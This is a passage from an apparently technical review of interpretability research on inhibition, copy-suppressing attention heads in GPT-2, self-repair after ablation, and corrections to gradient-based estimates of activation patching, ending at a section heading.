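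The inhibition was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These high proportions are partly expected, because trained channels generally have some negative weights, the definition covers any pattern that lowers the activation, and the researchers chose the patches with the lowest activations in the whole validation set.

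The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. With a larger patch of 64 × 64 pixels, the average for VGG19 fell to −0.38. A ReLU's output can't be negative, so these averages must have been taken before the ReLU. A strongly negative sum in the patched corner could lower the average without weakening the channel's response to the animal in the rest of the photograph, and the ReLU would then set that sum to zero. The measure for ViT-B/16 has a similar weakness, since it takes the lowest value at any position in the image. Hesse and colleagues chose it because the patches had little effect at the position the transformer uses for its final answer.

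A test on ResNet-50's predictions avoids this problem. For each photograph the network classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues identified the most important late channel and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the photograph's border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch that shows another animal is also positive evidence for that animal. When they prevented the patches from raising any neuron's activation, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Inhibition alone therefore does change some predictions, but far fewer than 84%. The effect might be larger if the patches targeted more than one channel.

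Inhibition also varied in strength between layers of ResNet-50. The least activating patches had a large effect in the first and last blocks of layers, but in the two middle blocks they lowered the average by only about 15 to 25% compared with random patches. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the middle layers mainly build features from things that are present, and that the absence of those features becomes useful once the network has to choose between classes.

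Their examples fit this explanation. Channels that respond to features of one class often encode the absence of features from a similar class. For instance, features of a Leonberger, a much larger breed, inhibit one channel that supports "Border Collie". The researchers chose the three clearest patches out of eight for each illustration, so the channels look easier to interpret than they are. As a check, they classified the patches with ResNet-50, which assigned at least one patch in each of the three illustrated cases to a class related to the proposed concept.

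*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured the inhibition that active units produce in ResNet-50, by applying Integrated Gradients to hidden units across 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Some highly active units lowered the score of the predicted class, which could not be seen from their activations alone. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions also tended to have large negative ones at others, so adding up a channel's contributions would cancel much of its effect. Positive and negative contributions were less closely related in later layers. Because Melander and colleagues explained the top-scoring class on each photograph, their method can show inhibition from features that are present, but not from features whose absence helped that class to win.

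### Removing a bias from a skin-lesion classifier

Attempts to correct a model can also fail because the model encodes the absence of a feature. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, benign lesions often appear beside colourful patches, and a classifier can learn to use the patches instead of the lesions. Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version of this bias by adding a synthetic patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

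A standard remedy adds a penalty to the training objective. For an image x of class t, with A(x, t) for the attribution map of that class's score and P for a mask that is 1 inside the colourful patch and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is proportional to

|A(x, t) · P| / |P|

This discourages the network from using the patch to raise the score of the correct class. In the training data, only benign images have patches, so the penalty applies only to the benign score.

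But the classifier compares a benign score with a malignant score. A patch can favour "benign" by raising the first or by lowering the second, and the penalty leaves the second route open. Hesse and colleagues therefore added the same penalty for the other class, t′, which is a use of non-target attribution:

|A(x, t′) · P| / |P|

They doubled the weight of the standard version's single penalty to make the comparison fair. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on new images, averaged over five training runs.

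| Penalty during training | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Benign score only | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Both scores | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

With the standard penalty, the classifier still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. When the patches appeared on malignant images instead of benign ones, it classified only 17% of those images as malignant. Two other results suggested that the penalty had worked. Accuracy on test images without patches rose from 0.51 to 0.77, and on images with the original bias, the share of attribution inside the patch fell from 0.40 to 0.08.

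Penalising both scores raised this figure to 43%. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the method removed the bias, because accuracy on images without patches was 0.81, the same as for a classifier trained on unbiased data. The detailed results suggest that some of the bias remained. The classifier trained on unbiased data correctly identified 84% of benign lesions and 77% of malignant ones, while the corrected classifier identified 74% and 88%. The corrected classifier therefore called more lesions malignant when there was no patch, as would be expected if it still relied on the patch's absence. It also misclassified more than half of the malignant images with patches.

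The second penalty also helped when the bias affected only half of the training images, raising accuracy with reversed patches from 0.46 to 0.64. The improvement was smaller for a vision transformer, from 0.56 to 0.60.

Doctors face a related problem when a model classifies a scan as tumour-free, because the scan contains nothing to highlight as an explanation. *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) presents a method that uses the model and a dataset to compute a template of the missing features in advance, then projects it onto each new scan. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on proprietary models, but it can't identify the units responsible for the inhibition.

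### Unnatural insertions and other activation functions

The definition of an encoded absence requires adding a concept without changing anything else, which is impossible in a photograph. A pasted patch covers something and leaves edges, and removing an object means filling the gap with something else. Hesse and colleagues could compare pasting with a more faithful intervention in two tasks, because they had generated the concept themselves. In the green-pixel task, both interventions lowered the output from 0.22 to −0.11. In the skin-lesion task, adding the colourful patch in the original way lowered the malignant score from −0.06 to −0.73, while pasting in a patch lowered it to −0.98, exaggerating the drop by more than a third. No comparable check exists for a concept such as a dog's snout.

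How to interpret a minimising image also depends on the activation function. With a symmetric function such as tanh, a strongly negative activation can carry as much information as a strongly positive one. A neuron could signal a snout's presence by becoming negative, and the minimising image would then show what the neuron detects. Hesse and colleagues leave recognising such neurons to future work.

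They treat GELU and similar functions as smooth versions of ReLU, to which the same reasoning applies. Evidence from language models makes this less certain. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the roughly 1% of neurons in each MLP layer whose sums were distributed least like a bell curve, and replaced only their negative sums with zero. This sharply reduced accuracy on grammar tests in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and reduced it less in Qwen3 8B. To damage Mistral's general text prediction equally by changing the neurons whose sums were distributed most like a bell curve, Kong and colleagues had to alter about half of each layer, and Mistral's grammar remained largely intact. Negative sums are part of the signal in the neurons they first selected, so an input that minimises one of those neurons may not be an inhibitor in any useful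 sense.

Hesse and colleagues, who tested only image classifiers, suggest that non-target attribution could also reveal which concepts lower the score of a language model's next token. The nearest evidence comes from a vision-language model. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-v1.5 yes-or-no questions about pictures, including some about things that weren't there. They found neurons whose activations depended on whether the picture contained what the word named. Setting 900 of these neurons to zero, about 0.26% of the total, reduced accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no" from 48.0% to 41.5%. Doubling their activations raised it to 50.5%, and changing random neurons made almost no difference. The neurons evidently help the model detect that something is missing. Kim and colleagues didn't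 trace what lowers their activations when the object is present, so it is unknown whether they work through inhibition.

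## An attention head in GPT-2 that suppresses copying

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. One of them, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from 0), mostly lowers the scores of words that the model is about to repeat. Some methods find L10H7 easily because it is active while it suppresses, but it also distorts the results of ablating other heads.

### Two heads that lower the right answer

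Researchers found L10H7 while studying indirect object identification, the task that Li and Janson later used to test optimal ablation. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) scored GPT-2 small by the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

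To find the heads behind this preference, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They first patched each head's routes to the logits that pass through no other attention head, using replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching any of three heads, called name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised the difference, so both heads normally reduce the preference for "Mary". They called these two heads negative name movers.

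The weights were consistent with this. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative heads' output, the figure was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

Four other heads, in layers 7 and 8, inhibit the name movers' attention to "John", so more of it goes to "Mary". None of the four has a large direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues found them by patching the path from each head to the name movers.

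The full circuit for the task has 26 heads, and its logit difference differs from the whole model's by 0.46. A simpler circuit that omits the negative heads and some backup heads differs by only 0.1. A researcher who stops looking once a circuit reproduces the model's performance could therefore miss the suppressing heads, as Chen and colleagues' work on logic gates would also suggest.

### Copy suppression in three steps

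McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what L10H7 does on ordinary text. They describe the mechanism in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

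The softmax then gives more probability to the other tokens, including the correct one, "war". This can happen without any change in the logit of "war", so L10H7's measured contribution depends on the choice of output score. The head may contribute nothing to the logit of "war" alone, but it contributes positively to the logit of "war" minus that of "love". In the names task it suppresses "Mary", the correct answer, so its contribution is negative, and earlier studies found a head that seemed to favour the wrong answer.

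To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. On average the head improves the model's predictions, though it harms almost as many as it helps. It is not known why training produces such a head. One proposal is that it corrects overconfidence. Removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

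### Evidence from the weights

The weights of an attention head form two circuits. The attention circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output circuit determines what it writes when it attends to a token.

To study the output circuit, McDougall and colleagues computed, for each token in the vocabulary, how every logit would change if L10H7 attended only to that token. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the change in the token's own logit should be among the lowest. It was among the ten lowest for 84.70% of tokens. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

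A similar table for the attention circuit pairs each token the model might be predicting with each token the head might attend to. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the strongest match was the same token. To test whether L10H7 was instead a simpler head that looks for earlier copies of the current token, McDougall and colleagues used the current token in place of the predicted one, and the match became much weaker.

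Both tables assume that the head's input represents only one token, but real inputs contain more. When McDougall and colleagues reduced an attended token's representation on real text to this ideal form, L10H7's attention to the token typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

### How much of the head's effect the mechanism explains

McDougall and colleagues also designed an ablation that removes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. It has two parts:

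- For each token the head attends to, keep only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit.
- Keep the output only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, and replace the rest with averages.

They then compared the damage with that of an ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect. Their measure of damage was the KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's predicted probabilities don't change and grows as they move apart. With D for the average divergence,

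effect preserved = 1 − D(tailored ablation) / D(mean ablation)

The result was 76.9%. The restriction on the output preserved 81.1% when used alone, and the restriction on attention preserved 95.2%.

L10H7 scored higher than any other head in the last three layers, but many of those heads also scored above 50%, so a fairly high score doesn't by itself identify a copy suppressor. L10H7's score also drops to 45% when measured by the absolute change in the model's prediction error instead of the KL divergence. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only the strength of each prediction. This preserved 25%, or 61% after they allowed for related words and fitted an adjustment for each token. On this evidence, copy suppression is clearly the head's main function, but the exact share is uncertain.

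### What direct contribution finds

Most of L10H7's effect on prediction error comes through its direct path to the output. Measuring signed direct contribution therefore detects it, giving it a large negative score in the names task. L10H7 is also active in the run that researchers want to explain, unlike the inhibitor B in the three-unit network. The same method missed B in the run where Y was high because S had silenced it.

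Many searches keep only the parts of a model that help produce the answer. McDougall and colleagues warn that such a search can leave out negative heads and so give a false account of the model.

Even with its sign, a head's direct contribution doesn't show what activated the head. A score of −1 for "Mary" could come from a head that always lowers names, or from one that responds to the name movers' prediction of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the negative heads' input from the name movers with values from a sentence with other names. The negative heads normally attend more to "Mary" than to "John". After the change, the gap in attention was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10, so the name movers' output does direct the suppression. But the predicted token is only part of the signal. A component of the name movers' output that has no effect on the logit of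 "Mary" mattered slightly more to L10H7's attention than the component that does.

The two negative heads also form a small disinhibition circuit. L10H7 lowers a token's logit directly but also raises it indirectly, because L11H10, one layer later, then suppresses the token less. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on prediction error to this route, although blocking it made little difference to the KL divergence. A list of direct contributions would show a smaller negative score for L11H10, but not that L10H7 caused the reduction.

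### Why ablation understates the name movers

The name movers raise the logit of "Mary" directly and lower it through the negative heads. In the terms of mediation analysis, their direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the logit and causes a negative head to subtract 1. Removing the name mover takes away the 2, but the negative head then has nothing to suppress and stops subtracting its 1. The logit falls by only 1. That is the correct total effect, but it is half of what the name mover was adding. (Opposed effects can also cancel in gradient estimates of patching.)

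This is one form of self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for the removal of an earlier part. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair came from the negative heads. After removing the name movers, they calculated the change in each later head's direct contribution as a share of the total change. The negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together accounted for 39% of the total.

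Much of the rest came from backup heads, which begin to copy "Mary" once the name movers are removed. This may happen because the backup heads' weights make them attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and raise the logit of any name they attend to. The name movers therefore inhibit the backup heads, and removing the name movers disinhibits them. This is preemption in Mueller's sense, since one cause keeps another from acting.

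Ablating one head at a time in the intact model is a poor way to find these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads of GPT-2 small, including eight known backup heads. When it ranked them by the effect of removing each head alone, a backup head had a 0.60 chance of outranking one of the other heads, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. The chance was 0.94 when it ranked them by how much each head's effect grew after the name movers were removed.

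### Does the inhibition exist before the damage?

Words such as "repair" and "backup" suggest that a unit switches on in response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the inhibition is there all along and that ablation merely releases it. They varied the signal in an important unit gradually instead of deleting it. Let λ be 1 when the unit has its normal value, −1 when it has its value from a prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. They found that a later unit's contribution to the answer follows roughly a straight line:

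E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the later unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the important unit, and γ is the strength of the connection between the two units. If γ is negative, the later unit contributes more as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

The formula shows how ablation could miss a counterweight. If own is 2 and γ is −2, the unit contributes 2 − 2 = 0 in the normal run, so ablating it there changes nothing, even though the important unit constantly inhibits it. When λ is 0, the unit contributes 2.

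Ahmad and colleagues tested the formula in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at other values, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the names task, seven of the ten heads the method could test fitted the formula, and all seven were counterweights.

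A unit that stayed inactive until the signal fell below some threshold would produce a bend instead of a straight line, so the results suggest that the inhibition is present from the start. The proportion of counterweights probably doesn't hold for models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

### The Hydra effect and the size of the model

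McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair on a larger scale in Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed whole layers one at a time. For most layers, removal did less damage than the layer's direct contribution suggested, even though removing a layer can also harm the layers that depend on it.

When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the model's leading prediction, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the prediction was missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them changed with depth, and when layer 23 of 32 was removed, almost all of the repair came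 from MLP layers that had stopped suppressing the prediction.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. But Chinchilla 7B also shows self-repair, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so self-repair must have some other cause as well.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families self-repair on ordinary text when a single head is removed. The repair was incomplete but varied greatly between tokens, and on some it more than made up for the lost head. One cause they identified involves no later head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies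 what remains. In effect, each head had been shrinking the contributions of the others. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may explain about 30% of self-repair, and they doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these causes with an exact accounting of the names task:

fall in output = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − change from rescaling

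In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing the ten heads that contributed most to the right name caused later parts of the model to restore 0.97 logits. Backup responses supplied 0.51 of this and reduced suppression supplied 0.32, which leaves 0.14 for rescaling. The negative heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits before the removal, so they had little suppression left to release.

The same accounting in the Pythia models showed that repair shrinks as models grow. Gupta and colleagues compared models at the point where the removed heads had been contributing 0.5 logits:

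| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal suppression, as a share of the logit difference | 25% | 5% |
| Part of the 0.5 logits left after released suppression | 27% | nearly 90% |
| Final change in the logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |

In the small model, removing the heads slightly improved the answer, so ablation alone would suggest that they were unimportant or even harmful. In the large model, ablation revealed about three-quarters of what the heads contributed.

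A possible reason is that the middle layers of small models raise the preference for the right name too far and later layers reduce it. In the four smaller Pythia models, this preference rose above its final level in the middle layers and then fell back, but in the two largest it did not. Gupta and colleagues saw the excess and the suppression develop together in training, but they didn't manipulate either, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. We also can't assume that every large model shows less self-repair. Chinchilla 7B restored far more than Pythia 12B, but the two studies differed in task, model family and kind of ablation.

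### When later heads erase earlier output

Direct contribution and ablation also disagree when one part of a network cancels another. McGrath and colleagues compare this with self-repair in a simple model. A unit's activation x is normally equal to the input u, and the output is

y = x + f

where f comes from a later unit. In erasure, f is always −x. In self-repair, f is 0 while x has its normal value and u after an ablation. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, at 0 with erasure and at u with self-repair. The direct contribution of x is u in both cases too. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure f before and after the ablation. It goes from −u to 0 in erasure, and from 0 to u in self-repair.

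*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes erasure in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer. Head L0H2 writes to the residual stream in the first layer, and its output stays there almost unchanged until the third, where six of the eight heads write vectors that point the opposite way. Together they typically remove 90.7% of what L0H2 wrote. When Janiak and colleagues hid L0H2's output from these six heads, 91% of it remained after that layer's attention heads had acted, compared with 12% normally. The six heads were therefore reacting to L0H2's output, not writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

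Because other heads erase L0H2's output, its direct contribution to a prediction overstates its importance. Across predictions on ordinary text, the contributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads were strongly negatively correlated (r = −0.702). Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts designed to make L0H2 appear important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". L0H2 made a sizeable direct contribution in favour of "bottom" over "top". This contribution remained when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so it could not have depended on the sentence. The other heads with the largest contributions lost much of theirs in the same test.

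A search for suppression could produce a false positive in this case. L0H2's positive score is a real term in the sum, but later heads largely cancel it. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing varied prompts and adding activation patching, which includes the effects on later heads. Their example comes from one head in a small model.

More recent work suggests that partial erasure is common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write a vector partly opposed to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more. GPT-2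 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern, so we can't reliably judge from GPT-2 how often layers undo each other's work.

### How suppressing heads develop during training

Researchers can't tell from a finished model whether copying or suppression developed first. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked performance on the names task during the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three models preferred the repeated name for a time. At its worst, the 160M model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, even though its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving.

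Dahiya and Blondin selected a group of heads that seemed to cause the error and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name. The preference for the right name improved in all three models. When the researchers changed the name that these heads read from the start of the sentence, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, so they were copying.

They then found the head that did most to suppress the repeated name at the end of training, and traced it back to the model's worst point:

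| Model | Head | Attention to the repeated name, worst point → end | Direct contribution to that name's logit, worst point → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | L8H9 | 0.9% → 93.4% | −0.03 → −6.22 |
| 410M | L12H12 | 6.2% → 33.6% | −0.005 → −2.10 |
| 1B | L11H0 | 1.4% → 52.7% | −0.03 → −7.27 |

In the 160M model, attention rose from 0.9% to 84.9% within 1,000 training steps, as accuracy began to recover. To test whether the change in this head mattered, Dahiya and Blondin put its final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final logit differences in the 160M model, 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. The change in this head therefore accounts for a substantial part of the recovery.

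The Pythia heads and GPT-2's negative heads both suppress a name, but the Pythia heads lower the logit of the wrong name and the GPT-2 heads lower that of the right one. A search for components that favour the right answer would therefore keep the Pythia heads and drop the GPT-2 heads. The attention and contribution figures for the Pythia heads match the last two steps of copy suppression. They don't establish the first step, in which an earlier prediction of the name triggers the suppression, as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7.

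### A wider gap between direct contribution and patching

Direct contribution and patching can rank parts of a model very differently even when nobody has identified suppression. *reward-lens* compared the two methods in Skywork and ArmoRM, which are reward models: they score answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. It ranked each model's 64 attention and MLP layers by the size of each layer's direct contribution to the score, and again by the effect of replacing the layer's activations with those from a worse answer.

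The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. It would be close to 1 if the rankings agreed. On one question about helpfulness, Skywork's last MLP layer had the largest direct contribution, 5.60 points of reward, but patching the late MLP layers had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP layer had the largest effect, 30.31 points.

This gap can arise without inhibition, because every later layer depends on the first, so the first can have a large indirect effect while contributing little directly. *reward-lens* attributes the weak effect of the late layers to redundancy, with other routes making up for what patching removes. The comparison also ignored signs, and its individual correlations are uncertain because it used only three pairs of answers for each model.

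## Gradient estimates of patching in larger language models

Patching every neuron activation of Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs, or about a month at a thousand runs per second. That is for one pair of prompts, and researchers often want an average over many pairs.

Attribution patching avoids this computation, but its estimates can be badly wrong. Kramár and colleagues blamed its false negatives on saturation and cancellation, proposed a remedy for each, and called the combined method AtP*. Much of the later work on correcting the estimates responds to theirs.

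### Saturated attention

An attention head scores each position it can attend to by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. When one score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1, and a small change in the score barely changes the weight.

If only one key's score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose the key starts at 8 on this curve, where its weight is 0.9997. The contrast input would move it to −2, where its weight is 0.12, so the true change is −0.88. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0003, so a linear estimate gives −10 × 0.0003, or about −0.003.

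Kramár and colleagues avoid this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only from there on:

estimate = (new attention weights − old attention weights) · ∂y/∂(attention weights)

The fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. In a test on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, many of the false negatives were queries and keys that strongly changed a head's attention when patched, and the fix greatly reduced their number.

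The fix recomputes only the first nonlinear step after the patched unit. If a later unit is saturated, the estimate still depends on that unit's slope.

### Routes that cancel

Suppose a unit has a direct effect of +5.0 and an indirect effect of −4.9, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 2%, the estimated total effect is 5.0 − 4.998 = 0.002, which is 50 times too small. A 2% error would be harmless in most units, but here it can move the unit from the middle of a ranking to the bottom.

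To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. They call this GradDrop. With a and a′ for the unit's activations on the original and contrast inputs, its score is

score = 1/(L − 1) · Σ |(a′ − a) · (∂y/∂a with layer ℓ blocked)|

summed over the layers ℓ and then averaged over prompt pairs. Take the unit above in a 12-layer model, and let its whole indirect effect pass through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 5.0. Blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves 0.002. The score is (5.0 + 10 × 0.002)/11, or about 0.46. That is too high, but the unit is no longer hidden, and patching it will reveal the true effect.

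To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three Pythia-12B neurons that GradDrop did most to recover. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with a direct effect. A ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effects nearly cancel the direct one. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

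GradDrop takes absolute values, so it can't distinguish a unit that raises the output from one that lowers it. It also works only if the opposing routes pass through different layers. If a unit excites one neuron and inhibits another in the same layer, blocking that layer removes both routes, while blocking any other layer leaves the cancellation in place. The method needs one backward pass per layer, and Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single prompt pairs. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so averaging over many prompts already reduces the problem.

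Even a perfect estimate of this unit's total effect would be only 0.1. GradDrop corrects errors in estimating total effects and, partly by accident, also highlights units whose large effects actually cancel.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang look for the source of the error in general. Write δ for the change in activation, a′ − a. The true effect of patching is

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

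The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The remainder shrinks with the cube of δ. One extra backward pass computes the middle term for a given δ without constructing H. The proposed correction adds this term to the estimate.

The same term also provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as

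R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |gradient · δ|

If R is close to 0, curvature hardly affects the estimate. If R is near 1, curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

Most of the error in gradient estimates of patching comes from how later parts of the network respond, which is also where inhibition and self-repair take place. A shortcut that corrects the estimates using only the curvature of the activation function at the patched unit produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

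When δ is large, a single correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into several equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
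| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

Zhang and Wang report that their best result at this scale is an 82% reduction in error, from 19.78 to 3.54. On factual prompts, the same model's error fell by only 8%, so curvature can't be the only source of error there. For Pythia 410M, the correction more than doubled the error until they split the correction into steps.

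In GPT-2 small, the correction partly fixed a false negative. Head L4H11, which Zhang and Wang describe as detecting repeated tokens, has the seventh-largest effect on the names task. Attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 marked the estimate as suspect, and the correction raised the head to 12th. These rankings ignore the sign of each effect, so suppressing heads are easy to mislabel. In the same appendix, L10H7 is labeled a name mover, although earlier studies found that it suppresses the name.

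Since the correction takes more computation than the estimate, Zhang and Wang suggest applying it only where R is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia 410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma 2 2B, and correcting their estimates lowered the median error by 10.1%, 23.9% and 30.1%. In a separate test on Pythia 410M, the same threshold flagged 40% of components, so the share flagged evidently depends a lot on which components and prompts a researcher includes. In that test, the threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

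### Changing the backward pass

Other researchers replace the gradient with a quantity that behaves better. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced relevance patching, which keeps the form of attribution patching:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ρ

The coefficient ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, working backwards. Its rules treat some parts of the computation as constants:

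- Attention weights stay fixed, so only the information a head copies can change.
- The rescaling before each layer stays fixed.
- An activation function such as GELU, which multiplies x by Φ(x), becomes multiplication by a fixed Φ(x).

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the names task, in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. The largest improvements were for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956, with about the same amount of computation.

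A correlation that high mostly reflects the components with large effects, so it doesn't rule out a few serious misses. The rule for attention makes some likely because it treats the attention weights as constants, so a unit that acts by changing where a head attends gets no credit through that head. The four GPT-2 heads that turn the name movers' attention away from "John" work this way. Another optional rule gives positive contributions more weight than negative ones, which would make it a poor choice for finding inhibition.

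Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, keep the attention weights variable and deal with another problem they cause. Let sⱼ be the weight on position j and gⱼ the effect of that weight on the output. The gradient for the attention score of position j is

sⱼ · Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

summed over the other positions k. If two positions carry the same information and share all the attention, gⱼ equals gₖ and the gradient is zero. Removing either position's score also changes nothing, because the softmax moves the attention to the other one. Only removing both affects the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Recomputing the softmax, as AtP* does, wouldn't help, since the true effect of patching one score really is close to zero.

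They therefore aim to estimate what would happen if several components changed together. They modify the backward pass in three ways. They recompute the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the attention weights, so that positions with different information contribute to the sum and the gradient does not vanish. They also hold the rescaling step fixed, as relevance patching does. Finally, they halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 gives factors of 4 × 3 and 5 × 3, the product is 180, so removing the input would lower it by 180, but the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 360.

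This method achieved the best overall results on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether the selected connections reproduce a model's behaviour. For individual heads, however, Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. They attribute this to the difference in aim. A search for inhibitors that do the same job needs their joint effect, but the method covers only redundancy that comes from attention and rescaling.

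### Learning the error from a few real measurements

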